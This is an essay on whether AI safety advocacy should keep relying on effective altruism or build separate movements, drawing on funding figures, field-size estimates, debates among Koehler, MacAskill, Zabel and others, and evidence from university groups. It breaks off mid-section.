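# Should AI safety advocacy work through existing movements or build new ones?

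## What is being chosen, and how did AI safety come to depend on effective altruism?

AI safety is the effort to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing severe harm through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. For about a decade, much of its funding and many of its recruits have come from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find and pursue the ways of doing the most good. In *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well*, Koehler (2025) considers whether people concerned about AI safety should strengthen EA or create a new movement devoted to making AI go well. Koehler, who directs the web programme at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, favours strengthening EA.

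"Making AI go well" is a wider aim than "AI safety". Many people take the older phrase to mean technical work on misalignment, where an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend. Koehler is also concerned with people using AI to seize power, engineered diseases, the treatment of digital minds, and a slow loss of human influence not caused by any single accident. So part of the disagreement about vehicles (the movements, communities, coalitions or organisations through which people recruit and act) is about how many of these problems a vehicle must address.

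### Four kinds of vehicle

A social movement is many people and groups acting together over time, largely outside official channels, to bring about or resist a change. Nobody has the authority to admit members or give them orders. The groups that want to halt the race for stronger AI, such as PauseAI, form a small movement. EA is a movement in a looser sense, since it has foundations, conferences and a newsletter, and many of its adherents work in government or at AI companies. Its boundaries are unclear. *EA Safety* (Rao, 2026), a critical essay by a blogger who has known the people involved for nearly twenty years, treats EA, AI safety and the online rationalist community as one "formation" and dismisses arguments about who belongs to it as a waste of time.

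A field is a body of professional work with its own jobs, training and institutions, and its members need not share a moral outlook. Alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values, has become a field. A programmer can enter through a research fellowship and take a job at a non-profit or an AI company without ever forming a view on how much to give to charity.

In a coalition, separate parties press for a shared goal while keeping their other aims. The Statement on AI Risk of May 2023 is an example. *Field Building Analysis*, an online compilation of figures on AI safety, lists among the statement's signatories the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of three direct competitors, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The example is a weak one because the signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be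 a global priority without agreeing on anything that anyone would have to do about it.

An organisation has staff, a budget and somebody who can make decisions for it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the oldest organisation in AI safety, sold its annual conference and changed its name within a few months in 2012 and 2013. Nobody can make decisions like these for EA.

People who argue about "leaving EA" often conflate these. One person may mean that research fellowships should stop recruiting through EA student groups, which concerns the field. Another may mean that voters need something to join. Both could be right, and deciding on one proposal doesn't decide the other.

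### Five tasks

Supporters of AI safety want a vehicle for at least five tasks:

- recruiting talent, meaning people who can do research, write policy or run an organisation;
- choosing priorities among dangers and remedies;
- raising money;
- persuading officials;
- mobilising the public to vote, protest or complain in large numbers.

A vehicle that does one of these well may do another badly, sometimes for the same reason. MATS, a programme that pairs beginners in alignment research with mentors, accepted between 3% and 5% of its 1,220 applicants in the summer of 2024, according to *Field Building Analysis*. That selectivity is sensible for finding researchers, but a campaign that turned away 95% of its volunteers would fail. It also causes problems within recruitment. The same compilation reports that training programmes select so strongly for research skill that operations, communications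 and policy work are short of people.

Relying on a few rich donors has a similar drawback. They can finance a research field quickly, but opponents can then use them to discredit it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) reports that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has dismissed public warnings about AI as propaganda paid for with "unaccountable dark money". The article, whose publisher's main funder has close ties to EA, describes a field that for years focused on long technical posts and private meetings with researchers, executives and policymakers. This won the field access but left it with few allies outside those circles when public anger about AI arose, and industry lobbyists and populist politicians reached the public first.

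### Transhumanists, then rationalists

MIRI was founded to build the kind of AI it now warns about. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky, then twenty, started it in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and its tax filings gave its purpose as creating a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* traces its first audience to the mailing lists of transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome human biological limits. The institute sponsored the World Transhumanist Association's yearly conference in 2004 and 2005, and the investor Peter Thiel led a $100,000 matching drive for the institute that winter. Between 2000 and 2003 Yudkowsky had come to see that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, so the institute needed people to work on how to make one friendly.

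Transhumanists did not supply enough of the people the institute needed. In April 2003 Yudkowsky told one of the lists that it needed an executive director and bright programmers, and mentioned plans for a book on rationality that would attract talent. Yudkowsky then wrote a long series of essays on clear thinking, whose readers became the rationalist community. The essays appeared first on the blog Overcoming Bias, which started in 2006, and then on LessWrong, which *Rationalist community*, an encyclopedia article, dates to 2009.

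The evidence suggests that Yudkowsky built that community in order to staff AI safety, rather than finding it useful for that afterwards. *The Singularity Wars*, a short history posted on LessWrong in February 2013, judged the rationality work a very successful way to recruit but a distraction from the actual problem. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute at the time, replied in the comments that the turn had been "quite purposeful". He said that writing about high technology had attracted too few people who could think sanely about the future, so Yudkowsky first gathered a community around good thinking and then returned to AI. The writer he was answering conceded that this had brought in better people. Muehlhauser had an interest in making a long detour look planned, and he became director only in 2011, but the 2003 message, which predates the blogs, also suggests that the turn was deliberate.

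### Money, careers and recruits from EA

EA began with charitable giving. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities (Forlini and Nolan, 2026, *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). Early favourites included malaria nets and deworming pills. AI became a cause through EA's method of ranking causes by the good that each dollar does. If future generations are counted, even a small cut in the chance of human extinction ranks very high. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority.

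The two circles noticed each other early. A commenter on the 2013 history wrote that MIRI's closest relatives outside the study of existential risk (the risk of extinction or of permanent ruin) were the charity evaluator GiveWell, Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours. By late 2016 the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a training organisation that MIRI had spun off in 2012, was turning its workshops towards AI safety. *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety* includes EA students who were choosing careers in its list of the people CFAR most wanted to reach.

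Open Philanthropy, the largest foundation with roots in EA, then brought much more money. It gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, $3.75 million in 2017 and $7.7 million over two years in 2020. EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* puts the total at more than $14.7 million by July 2022. Across the field, the foundation gave about $64 million in 2024, roughly half the total that *Field Building Analysis* counts for that year, excluding companies' spending on their own research. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, has granted more than $205 million for work on advanced AI since January 2024.

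EA supplied people as well as money. 80,000 Hours steered graduates towards AI safety jobs, and donors close to EA paid for much of the training, including MATS. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has hired former staff of Coefficient Giving, the grant adviser Longview Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours. Eli Rose, who makes grants in both AI safety and EA at the foundation, commented on Koehler's memo that in 2020 it felt as if EA was necessary just to get people thinking about catastrophic risks from AI. Rose is hardly neutral, but the sums donated support at least the financial part of this account.

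EA has never dominated its older causes, and it accounts for a small part of the work on global health and animal welfare, as Transformer notes. Governments, churches and large charities had been working on global health for generations before EA began. EA dominates AI safety partly because it started so early, when there was almost nobody to join.

### Why so few others came before 2022

In AI safety's first decade, even the term "artificial intelligence" was a handicap. Funding and interest had collapsed in the "AI winter" of the early 1990s, and *The Singularity Wars* recalls a software start-up where nobody could use the phrase even inside the company, although a co-founder had a master's degree in AI. This stigma explains the 2000s better than the 2010s, when AI was fashionable again but few academics took the risk of extinction seriously. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University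 of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics wrote off alignment as "very fringe". The interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra compared their wariness to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. Exceptions included the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote about the dangers from Oxford, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who opened a centre at Berkeley in 2016. But public research agencies showed little interest in the subject, so anyone who wanted to work on it full-time had to find a private donor who already believed in it.

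There was also not much to campaign for. Rose remembers far fewer concrete proposals in 2020 than now. A union needs a threat to its members' jobs, and a church or a consumer group needs a harm it can describe to its audience. Before 2022, AI safety advocates mostly had an argument about machines that did not exist. This is probably the main reason other organizations stayed away, and it doesn't reflect particularly badly on them.

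The early community did not try very hard to bring them in, either. Its members feared that publicity would set off the race they wanted to prevent. According to Transformer, that fear was reasonable, because Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the warning to a general audience and helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. EA therefore became dominant both because others were not interested and because the people who were interested preferred to keep the group small.

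### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within a year AI safety was no longer an eccentric subject. Britain and the United States set up government institutes for AI safety in 2023. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" among computer science students. Campaign groups such as PauseAI formed, and by 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and local opponents of data centres were attacking the AI industry for their own reasons. People no longer need EA to see that AI matters. One of the anonymous colleagues whose comments Koehler published observed that people once had to be "weird enough" to see this before AI was everywhere.

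*Field Building Analysis* gives these estimates of the field's size in full-time equivalents, so two half-time workers count as one. The figures for 2015 and 2020 are very rough.

| Year | Technical | Policy, advocacy and other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| 2020 | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| 2022 | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| 2025 | 600 | 500 | 1,100 |

Technical work doubled in the three years after 2022 while non-technical work grew fivefold, so the field has been shifting towards jobs where dealing with outsiders matters most. The totals are surely too low, because they cover only organisations that present themselves as working on AI safety and miss many academics and company staff. 80,000 Hours, quoted in *Safety Research & Resources*, uses a broader definition and gives a figure of "several thousand people". Inside the companies, Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety.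 Headcounts Don’t*, roughly counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, according to the summary in Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*. These counts overlap, so they can't be added together.

The best figures on EA come from the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's main conferences and tracks how many people use its programmes. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) reports growth of 20–25% at every level of involvement in 2025, after two years of moderate decline. *Stewardship*, the centre's strategy paper, says that EA's momentum stalled after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of a leading EA donor. About 58,000 people explored EA in 2025, up from 47,000 the year before. Some 10,000 were actively involved, and 4,900 reached the level that the centre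 calls "committing to impact", mainly by attending one of its large conferences. The centre created its measure of involvement only at the start of 2025, so there are no comparable figures for the young movement of the 2010s.

A 2024 survey that Forlini cites found that effective altruists were about 69% male, 75% white and 70% left-leaning, with an average age of 32. Many of them work on poverty or farm animals, not AI. A few thousand committed people are plenty to staff a field of 1,100, but very few for a large protest or for swinging an election. The larger figure of 58,000 includes anyone who looked at three pages of the website, so it isn't evidence that more people would turn out or vote.

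## Why might effective altruism be the best vehicle available?

Koehler is less interested in how many people EA has than in what sort of people they are. The argument began as a memo for a meeting of EA organisers, and it defends a practical decision. 80,000 Hours now concentrates on AI, and Koehler wants its website to go on teaching EA's ideas and sending readers to EA groups. Set out as premises, the argument runs:

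1. Nobody yet knows which actions will make advanced AI go well, so the people working on it must judge for themselves and keep revising their plans.
2. Advanced AI will create situations that common-sense morality does not cover, so these people must also reason explicitly about what is right.
3. EA equips people, at least somewhat, to do both.
4. No existing rival does both as well, and a new movement would probably fail.

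Koehler concludes that building EA is worthwhile for the sake of AI alone, which is a weaker claim than calling EA "the best". Koehler's team also promotes the AI safety community, and Koehler thinks it would be reasonable to try to bring EA's qualities into that community instead.

### Why plans and morals might both need revising

To support the first premise, Koehler compares the effort to make AI go well to a start-up that is still testing products. A factory with a proven product can use as many workers as it can hire, but nobody has a proven method of making AI go well. Koehler partly accepts the counterargument that agendas have now taken shape, since people know more about what to do in areas such as the governance of AI chips. But worries about people using AI to seize power have surfaced only recently, and researchers are still working out what the problem is. Eli Rose, the grant-maker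 who recalled how few proposals there were in 2020, agrees, and thinks it very unlikely that people have already found every line of work worth pursuing before AI overtakes them.

A manager would naturally accept this premise more readily for strategists than for everyone else, because someone who secures a data centre or drafts a bill mostly needs to do that job well. A field of 1,100 people might need a hundred who keep rethinking the whole plan and a thousand who don't. So the premise supports having some EA-like people in the field, but not any particular number of them.

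Koehler gives two reasons for the second premise. Some of the coming decisions are of a new kind, such as whether AI systems should have rights, or whether it would be good for the United States to win the race to AGI. The AI industry is also full of money, hype and political power, which tempt people away from doing good. A moral community can help them resist by rewarding people who do what is right instead of what is profitable.

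A movement might do good without talking about morality, but Koehler distinguishes acting well from aiming to do what is right. Someone who feeds a hungry neighbour can act well without ever asking what morality requires, whereas someone who is moral *de dicto* sets out to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. Habit is a fair guide when people have long experience of similar cases, but they would have no such experience in a world transformed by AI.

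The reply has merit, but explicit moral reasoning can also lead people to abandon sound habits. Koehler's own example of an effective altruist who did harm is Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, who knew plenty of moral theory.

### Does EA supply both?

Koehler argues that EA's methods and projects are "constantly up for re-negotiation" because its aim is so abstract. Its teaching materials explain the reasons behind each priority and introduce concepts that carry over to new questions, such as scope sensitivity (caring more about a problem the more beings it affects) and moral patienthood (the question of whose interests count). Koehler's evidence of moral originality is longtermism, concern for invertebrates, work on s-risks (risks of suffering on an enormous scale) and earning to give (taking a well-paid job in order to donate). This originality has drawbacks as well as benefits, since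 Bankman-Fried made earning to give famous.

Koehler acknowledges that people in EA are divided on whether it is a moral project. One of Koehler's anonymous colleagues thinks in terms of "problems and opportunities" instead.

The claim that EA is flexible has met more serious objections. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, replied that EA's answer on AI safety is stuck and amounts to a talent programme for Anthropic. In 2026, Matt Reardon, a former adviser at 80,000 Hours, praised the best effective altruists for believing in their tools more than in their conclusions. A commenter made a gentler objection, that EA can't consist of such people and also treat AI safety as settled, citing Forethought, which used to fund doctoral students from many fields to study global priorities and is now a research group on superintelligence. People outside AI, who are best placed to notice a mistake, have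 less and less reason to come to EA's conferences.

Another commenter pointed out that EA money still goes to many causes, citing the $175 million that Coefficient Giving had added to the $100 million it already planned to give GiveWell for 2026. That is a good answer about funding, but it doesn't address the worry about who takes part in the arguments, and Koehler's premise depends on those arguments staying open.

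### How the rivals compare

Koehler scored three alternatives with ticks, crosses and question marks, and warned that the scores came from limited knowledge of each. In words, they are roughly these:

| | Rationalists | AI safety community | School for Moral Ambition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equips people to solve new problems | Yes | Doubtful | Plausibly |
| Explicitly moral | No, reasoning comes first | Doubtful, leaning no | Yes |
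| Morally innovative | Yes | No | Not yet |
| Focused on making AI go well | Yes | Mainly misalignment and misuse | No |

Koehler has doubts about the AI safety community because it has successfully become a profession. Professionals want concrete tasks and sensible proposals, and they don't often revisit first principles. Koehler also finds people in the community uneasy with questions that might set the welfare of AI systems against that of humans.

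The table has no column for EA, but by Koehler's account EA would do well on the first three rows and badly on the fourth, because it is not specifically about AI. EA therefore comes out ahead only if a lack of focus on AI is easier to fix than a lack of moral purpose. The result also depends on which rows the table includes. A trade unionist would have added rows for how many members each group has and whether any politician fears it.

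The School for Moral Ambition, a non-profit that the Dutch writer Rutger Bregman co-founded, tries to move talented people into work on major problems. Like EA, it scores well on moral purpose and badly on focus. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* lists food, tax and tobacco as the topics of its 2026 policy fellowships, and mentions AI safety only as an example of a problem that graduates might work on. Participants choose among problems by asking whether they are "sizable, solvable, and sorely overlooked", which is very close to EA's test of scale, tractability and neglectedness.

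Bregman (2026), the school's co-founder, recalls in *Yes, you should panic about AI* that when he met young researchers who had devoted their careers to rogue AI, he thought "what a waste of talent". He now believes that they were right and that the world is heading for catastrophe. In *If you've lost faith in this generation, watch this five-minute video*, Bregman (2026) reports that the school has student chapters at Princeton and nine other American campuses, and that 8% of Harvard's juniors applied for its first fellowship there. If the fellowships come to reflect his new view of AI, Koehler's main objection to the school will disappear, but his essay doesn't show that they will.

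### Regression to the mean

Another of Koehler's anonymous colleagues thought that a new movement would take too long and would probably be worse "for regression to the mean reasons". Regression to the mean is the tendency of an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one. On this view, EA happens to suit the task unusually well, and a new movement would probably suit it less well because most movements are closer to average.

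As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that movements' usefulness for AI follows a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so that about two-thirds of them score between 40 and 60. EA is known to score 65. A new movement would score 50 on average and have about a 7% chance of beating EA. If its founders had learned from EA's mistakes, that average might rise to 55 and the chance to 16%.

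But nobody has measured EA's score. People estimate it, and a movement is more likely to look outstanding when the errors happen to run in its favour. The same statistical effect therefore pulls down the estimate of EA. The correction is:

best guess = average + *r* × (estimate − average)

Here *r* is the share of the variation in estimates that reflects real differences between movements. If the real differences and the errors both have a standard deviation of 10, then *r* = 10² / (10² + 10²) = 0.5, and the best guess for EA falls from 65 to 57.5. If the judges also favour their own movement by five points, we subtract those first, and the best guess becomes 55.

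| Assumption | EA | New movement | Chance that the new one is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA's score is exact, new movement is average | 65 | 50 | 7% |
| EA's score is exact, founders choose well | 65 | 55 | 16% |
| EA's score is a noisy estimate, founders choose well | 57.5 | 55 | 42% |
| The estimate is also five points too kind | 55 | 55 | 50% |

The colleague's argument thus works only to the extent that people know how good EA is. A long record helps them judge this more accurately. If their errors were half as large, *r* would be 0.8 and EA's corrected score would be 62. But most of the people who judged EA in Koehler's memo belong to it, and correcting for random error doesn't remove any bias they have in its favor.

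Advocates could also try a new movement and drop it if it disappointed. If they could learn the true quality of both movements with no downside and keep the better one, the experiment would add only 0.3 points on average in the first row of the table, but 3.7 in the third. Koehler would dispute that there is no downside, because he expects a second movement to take time and cause confusion.

### MacAskill's "third way"

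MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, also prefers changing EA to starting afresh. He grants that nobody designing a movement for the purpose would come up with EA, but calls it "the closest we've got". Some of his colleagues see EA as a legacy movement that has done its work by drawing attention to AI. Others want it to return to global health and animal welfare. MacAskill proposes that EA keep its existing causes and also take on the problems of a society with AGI that conventional AI safety leaves out:

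- **How AI systems behave and how people treat them:** their character, their welfare, and their economic and political rights.
- **How people reason and decide:** AI-driven persuasion, and AI tools for better judgement and coordination.
- **Who holds power:** coups by people with AI's help, the preservation of democracy, and gradual disempowerment, in which humans slowly lose influence.
- **The long run:** the governance of space, s-risks, and "macrostrategy", the study of which of these problems matter most.

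In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill compared shaping AI character to choosing the personality of the entire world's workforce, including the advisers of heads of state. He said that a few people at a few companies currently make that choice.

MacAskill suggests that the added problems should take up 30% or more of EA's teaching material, and that the transition to a post-AGI society should account for about half of its online debate. Perhaps 15% of people in EA would work mainly on the new problems at first, rising to 30% or more, while at least half would consider moving into them within a few years. The Centre for Effective Altruism counts 4,900 people as committed, so 15% would be about 735. MacAskill admits that few organisations or fellowships in these areas could take people on, so most would have to do something else while they waited.

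MacAskill argues that EA should do this work because it suits people who are truth-seeking, ethically serious, sensitive to scale and willing to make personal sacrifices. He also says that technical safety researchers at some companies can start on about $1 million a year, including shares, so people with ordinary ambitions will fill many of those jobs. Hardly anyone gets rich by studying the rights of AI systems, so the people who do it need some other motive.

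MacAskill considers growing EA extremely valuable, but he thinks that extra effort would now do more good if it went into improving EA's culture. He borrows a formula from economics to explain why:

*V* = *A* × *K*ᵅ × *L*¹⁻ᵅ

*V* is the good that EA does, *K* its money, *L* its labour, and *A* its culture, institutions and knowledge. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, sets how much money matters relative to labour. If money and labour both double, a 10% improvement in *A* does twice as much good as before. MacAskill expects people who own shares in AI companies to donate billions of new dollars, so he thinks knowing how to use the money will soon be scarcer than the money. The formula supports putting more effort into EA's culture, but it applies equally to a new movement that started with a better *A*.

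Toby Ord, who founded Giving What We Can with MacAskill, used arithmetic to argue that all this matters even to people who expect AI to seize control. Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI takes over, and a 90% chance that humanity would waste most of the future's value even if it didn't. The chance of a very good future is then 1%. Removing either danger completely raises it to 10%. Halving both raises it to about 30% (0.55 × 0.55), and may well be easier. This result depends on the second danger being large. MacAskill calculated that if humanity would lose only half the value after avoiding a takeover, eliminating the risk of takeover would secure 50% of the possible value, while halving both dangers would secure 41%.

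Wei Dai, a former cryptography researcher, raised a more troubling objection. If some of the added problems can't be solved without pausing AI development for decades, people who build careers and reputations on solving them might be reluctant to admit that a pause is necessary. MacAskill replied that extra time has diminishing returns, so stretching six months to a year does at least as much good as stretching one decade to two. Dai pointed out that several problems may all need solving at once. In Dai's illustration, if time is in years, the chance of solving one problem is 50% immediately, 75% after ten years and 87.5% after twenty. The chances of solving four such problems are 6%, 32% and 59%, so the second decade helps slightly more than the first.

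Other critics questioned whether EA's way of thinking suits these problems. Raymond D, who works on gradual disempowerment, would not want to double the number of people in these areas if the newcomers were mostly consequentialists, who judge acts by their results. He thinks they tend to focus on individuals when the problem lies in cultures and institutions. A commenter called cb suspected that effective altruists overrate speculative philosophy because they enjoy it. Benjamin M. noted that AI ethicists outside EA were already studying some of these problems, such as the effect of AI on democracy. MacAskill replied to Dai that EA need not be the only hub, and that early alignment work was valuable even though almost all of it came from EA and the rationalists.

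By 2026 organisers were teaching this agenda to people inside and outside effective altruism. *Applications open Better Futures Fellowship Summer 2026* invites people who know EA's principles as well as people already engaged with AI safety. *AIS Collab is piloting an AGI preparedness course* describes a course that caters for people with no EA background and makes EA's foundations optional reading. If such courses succeed, that will support MacAskill's choice of problems but weaken the claim that people must come through EA to work on them.

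### Do EA-minded people do better work?

Rose believes that effective altruists in AI safety are still "person-for-person outperforming", for example in founding new research agendas. Caleb Parikh, another grant-maker, wrote in a comment on Koehler's memo that almost all the people he considers top contributors to making AGI go well hold EA-type values, whether or not they use the label. He named thirteen people who are at least close to EA, including the researchers Neel Nanda, Beth Barnes and Buck Shlegeris. MacAskill quotes the same list, explaining that many of his own examples are too sensitive to publish.

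Reardon similarly reports that when he asks the most impressive people he knows how they started, most tell him a classic EA story. Ben West, commenting on Koehler's memo, roughly estimated from experience that effective altruists made up less than 25% of trust and safety teams at leading AI companies, but more than 80% of the people on the least glamorous safety projects he had worked on.

These observations agree with one another and come from well-informed people, but those people also know a great many effective altruists, as Parikh acknowledged about himself. A list of successes shows little without the number of people who tried. If four-fifths of those who entered AI safety before 2020 came through EA, then four-fifths of today's leaders would have come through it even if EA made no difference to their work. Early entrants have also had more time to become prominent. Parikh also acknowledged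 that EA may no longer attract such people, and that some effective altruists have made the risks from AI much worse.

Two critics attacked the idea of a "top tier". titotal argued that the people shaping AGI are those who build it, and that they mostly don't share EA's values. Parikh replied that he had meant people with a positive influence. David T then asked who decides what counts as positive. If the top tier consists of small research institutes that EA judges most effective, and EA steers its members towards them, then effective altruists will naturally fill it. Researchers on cultural bias or job losses would list different people, few of them effective altruists. The exchange was too short to conclude that Parikh had no answer, but he did not offer a definition that someone outside EA could apply.

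Even if there is a real difference in performance, EA may not have caused it. One of Koehler's colleagues doubted that teaching EA's concepts achieves much by itself, and thought EA mainly finds people who already think that way and introduces them to each other. Koehler believes the teaching matters too. If EA mainly finds such people, another organisation could look for them under a different name. One university organiser's experience suggests this could work. cb recalls that in 2022 the AI safety group at their university was more serious and intellectually alive than the EA group, although people with EA values had started the AI safety group.

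Another advantage, Noah Birnbaum suggested, is that somebody who joined EA and changed causes before turning to AI has given some evidence of caring about more than status or money. That evidence was useful when AI safety offered neither. It will be weaker for recent recruits, who knew when they joined EA that the jobs were in AI.

A better study would follow everyone who applied to a training programme such as MATS, including those who later failed or left. Researchers would record each applicant's involvement in EA at the outset, along with age, education and previous research. Several years later, judges from inside and outside EA would rate the applicants' work without knowing their backgrounds. The judges would have to agree in advance on what counted as good work, which would deal with David T's objection.

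The sample would need to be large. Suppose 10% of people without an EA background produced outstanding work, against 15% of those with one. A study would need nearly 700 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The whole field had only about 600 technical staff in 2025. If an EA background doubled the rate to 20%, about 200 people in each group would be enough.

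MacAskill describes AI safety groups displacing EA groups on many campuses. Researchers could use this change to test whether EA improves people or merely selects them. They could compare students who arrived shortly before the change with those who arrived shortly after, at universities that switched in different years. If both sets of students went on to do equally good work, there would be little reason to send future safety researchers through EA first.

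## Should AI safety recruit and organise separately?

By 2022, at least one of EA's main grant-makers suspected that recruiting people through EA first was unnecessary. Claire Zabel, who led the Open Philanthropy team that funded the growth of EA's longtermist wing, wrote *EA and Longtermism* (Zabel 2023) as a memo for a retreat in July 2022 and published it the following June. It urged colleagues who worried mainly about existential risk to talk less about EA and longtermism when recruiting, and more about the risk itself.

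Most of those colleagues had taken up EA's habits of thought first, then often longtermism, and only then concern about the danger from AI, so they led newcomers through the same steps. Zabel asked them to imagine waking with no memory of EA and hearing that a catastrophe might be near. She doubted that they would look for help by first teaching people a demanding moral philosophy. She expected them to say simply that you and the people you love might die because a small group is being reckless with technology, and that it is noble to stop this.

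Zabel thought this plainer message would have been less convincing in 2012. Since then, AI had visibly improved, more credible people had voiced alarm, and Covid had shown how badly respected institutions could handle a disaster. She also worried that the older message put people off. Some found it too utilitarian or didn't think of themselves as do-gooders, and might seem to agree but then take a more exciting job. People with no interest in EA do much of the good in global health and farm animal welfare, and she expected the same could be true of existential risk. She was also uneasy about inviting people to explore how to do good while expecting them to settle on one answer.

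She proposed a "medium-sized reallocation" of recruiting effort for a few years, towards courses, events and groups about existential risk, while keeping EA's own route strong. She was unsure about setting up a rival to the EA Forum, the movement's main website for debate, because such sites tend to become natural monopolies. Some of the best evidence against her proposal came from her own observation in 2022 that she knew of relatively few people working full-time on AI or biological risks who had been drawn in by the plainer message alone. That is hard to interpret, since EA had spent most of the previous decade recruiting through its own route.

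### What does a recruit need to believe?

People can fear AI without being willing to make a career of AI safety. Suppose, to use an invented number, that one career lowers the chance of everybody dying by one in a million. It would save 8,000 lives on average across eight billion people, but it would improve the recruit's own chance of survival by only one in a million, and hardly anyone would change jobs for that. So fear for themselves and their families can draw people's attention to the problem, but to work on it they also need concern for strangers, curiosity or a good salary, though they don't need to care about people who will live in a thousand years.

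An altruist who cares only about people alive today must still decide whether AI is a better cause than malaria. *Talking about longtermism isn't very important*, an essay that largely sides with Zabel, drew two comments with opposite answers. One commenter, citing a paper that the commenter had co-written, put the cost of saving a living person by reducing existential risk at about $9,000 on the more optimistic assumptions. The same money would save about two people from malaria. The other supposed that an effort as expensive as the Manhattan Project, about $26 billion in today's money, would lower the risk by one percentage point:

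$26 billion ÷ (0.01 × 8 billion people) = $325 per life

At $9,000 a life, $26 billion would save 2.9 million people, which is equivalent to cutting the risk by only 0.036 percentage points. The nearly thirtyfold gap comes entirely from a disagreement about how much risk money can remove. The first commenter admitted there is little evidence to guide such estimates.

### Separation for EA's own sake

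MacAskill came to favour separation in 2023 for a different reason, which was to protect EA. He was replying to *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, an essay by a former president of Columbia University's EA club who had just left the movement. Three months after getting involved, the student had gone to a retreat where almost everybody said that AI safety was the most important cause, and had come home a self-proclaimed longtermist. Later, as a course leader, the student asked five participants to name the world's most pressing problem. Two chose AI safety, though neither had any background in AI. The leader steered those two towards conferences and advanced courses and didn't follow up with the other three. (A commenter objected, fairly, that two out of five is not much of a sign of groupthink.)

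MacAskill replied that AI safety was now big enough that it "should have its own movement, separate from EA". Global health and farm animal welfare already had their own movements, whereas AI safety was "more homegrown". He feared that AI safety would end up "eating EA", and thought this would be a major loss if AI progress slowed or the case for AI safety turned out to be wrong. He also understood that local groups drift towards AI because it is easier to count new AI safety researchers than people who have thought deeply and reached their own conclusions.

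Several people asked what separation would mean in practice. One suggested conferences, student groups and local meetings devoted to AI safety, whose membership would slowly diverge from EA's. Another thought it absurd to push out people who had come to AI safety through EA's principles. A third wondered whether AI safety needed to be a movement at all, since global health mostly isn't one.

Tom Barnes sketched a similar future in *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* (2023), in which AI safety would grow among machine-learning researchers, and EA would grow through other causes and as a movement for its general ideas. Barnes hoped EA would eventually have the same relationship to AI safety as it has to global health. That was far off. According to figures from a commenter, EA spent about $400 million on global health in 2021, less than 1% of the nearly $70 billion the world spent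 on health aid. In AI safety, Open Philanthropy supplied about half the money in 2024, and other funders would have had to put in more than $6 billion to bring its share down to 1%. AI safety can set up its own clubs and conferences within a year, but becoming independent of EA's money would take much longer.

### Evidence from universities

The fullest comparison is in *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* (2023), by an organiser who had helped to run the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and the AI alignment group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and before that had run Stanford's EA group. At MIT, AI safety programmes drew about five times as many applications as EA programmes after a year of similar outreach. The ratio was higher still among applicants with relevant skills. The alignment programmes attracted around two dozen students who had excelled in international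 competitions or had significant research experience, while the EA programmes attracted very few. The organiser reported roughly the same pattern at Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge, with slightly lower ratios, and found that graduate students and professors were also keener on the AI safety groups.

The essay calls this "experimental data", but nobody assigned students to either programme. A mathematician who was already curious about AI would naturally choose the AI group, even if an EA course would have been just as likely to make them a safety researcher. ChatGPT launched and FTX collapsed during the year of the comparison, which may have pushed applications to the two programmes in opposite directions. The organiser, who had spent that year building AI safety groups, gave ratios without the underlying counts and described the evidence as anecdotal.

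Applying to a programme also doesn't mean someone will go on to a career in safety. If EA turned one applicant in ten into a safety researcher, the AI safety programmes would produce as many by turning one in fifty into one. The organiser conceded that the new groups were too young for anybody to know how many of their recruits would become researchers, and that many of the people likely to matter most had got into EA first and switched to AI later. Some recruits may even make things worse by working to make AI more powerful. Someone in the discussion guessed that the groups produced one such researcher for every twenty working on safety. Others thought this much too hopeful, and one knew people who had been through AI safety programmes, hadn't found or wanted a safety job, and had gone into capabilities work instead.

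An organiser at Carnegie Mellon University saw little overlap between the people who came to AI safety events and those who came to EA events. This observation may be more useful than the ratios. If it is typical, a campus with both kinds of group reaches more people than a campus with only one.

James Herbert reported in February 2024, in the online discussion *How well are university groups doing post-FTX?*, that about 291 people completed an introductory EA course at a Dutch university group in 2022 and about 212 in 2023, a fall of 27%. These figures exclude AI safety courses, in which organisers had told Herbert there was a lot of interest. The fall is also measured from an unusually high year. A wider Dutch count, which adds the national and online courses, rose from 45 completions in 2021 to 402 in 2022, then fell to 298 and then to 190, which is still about four times the 2021 figure.

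More recently, EA's student groups have been growing. Li and colleagues give separate figures for a few pilot universities and for the larger set of groups in the Centre for Effective Altruism's general support programme:

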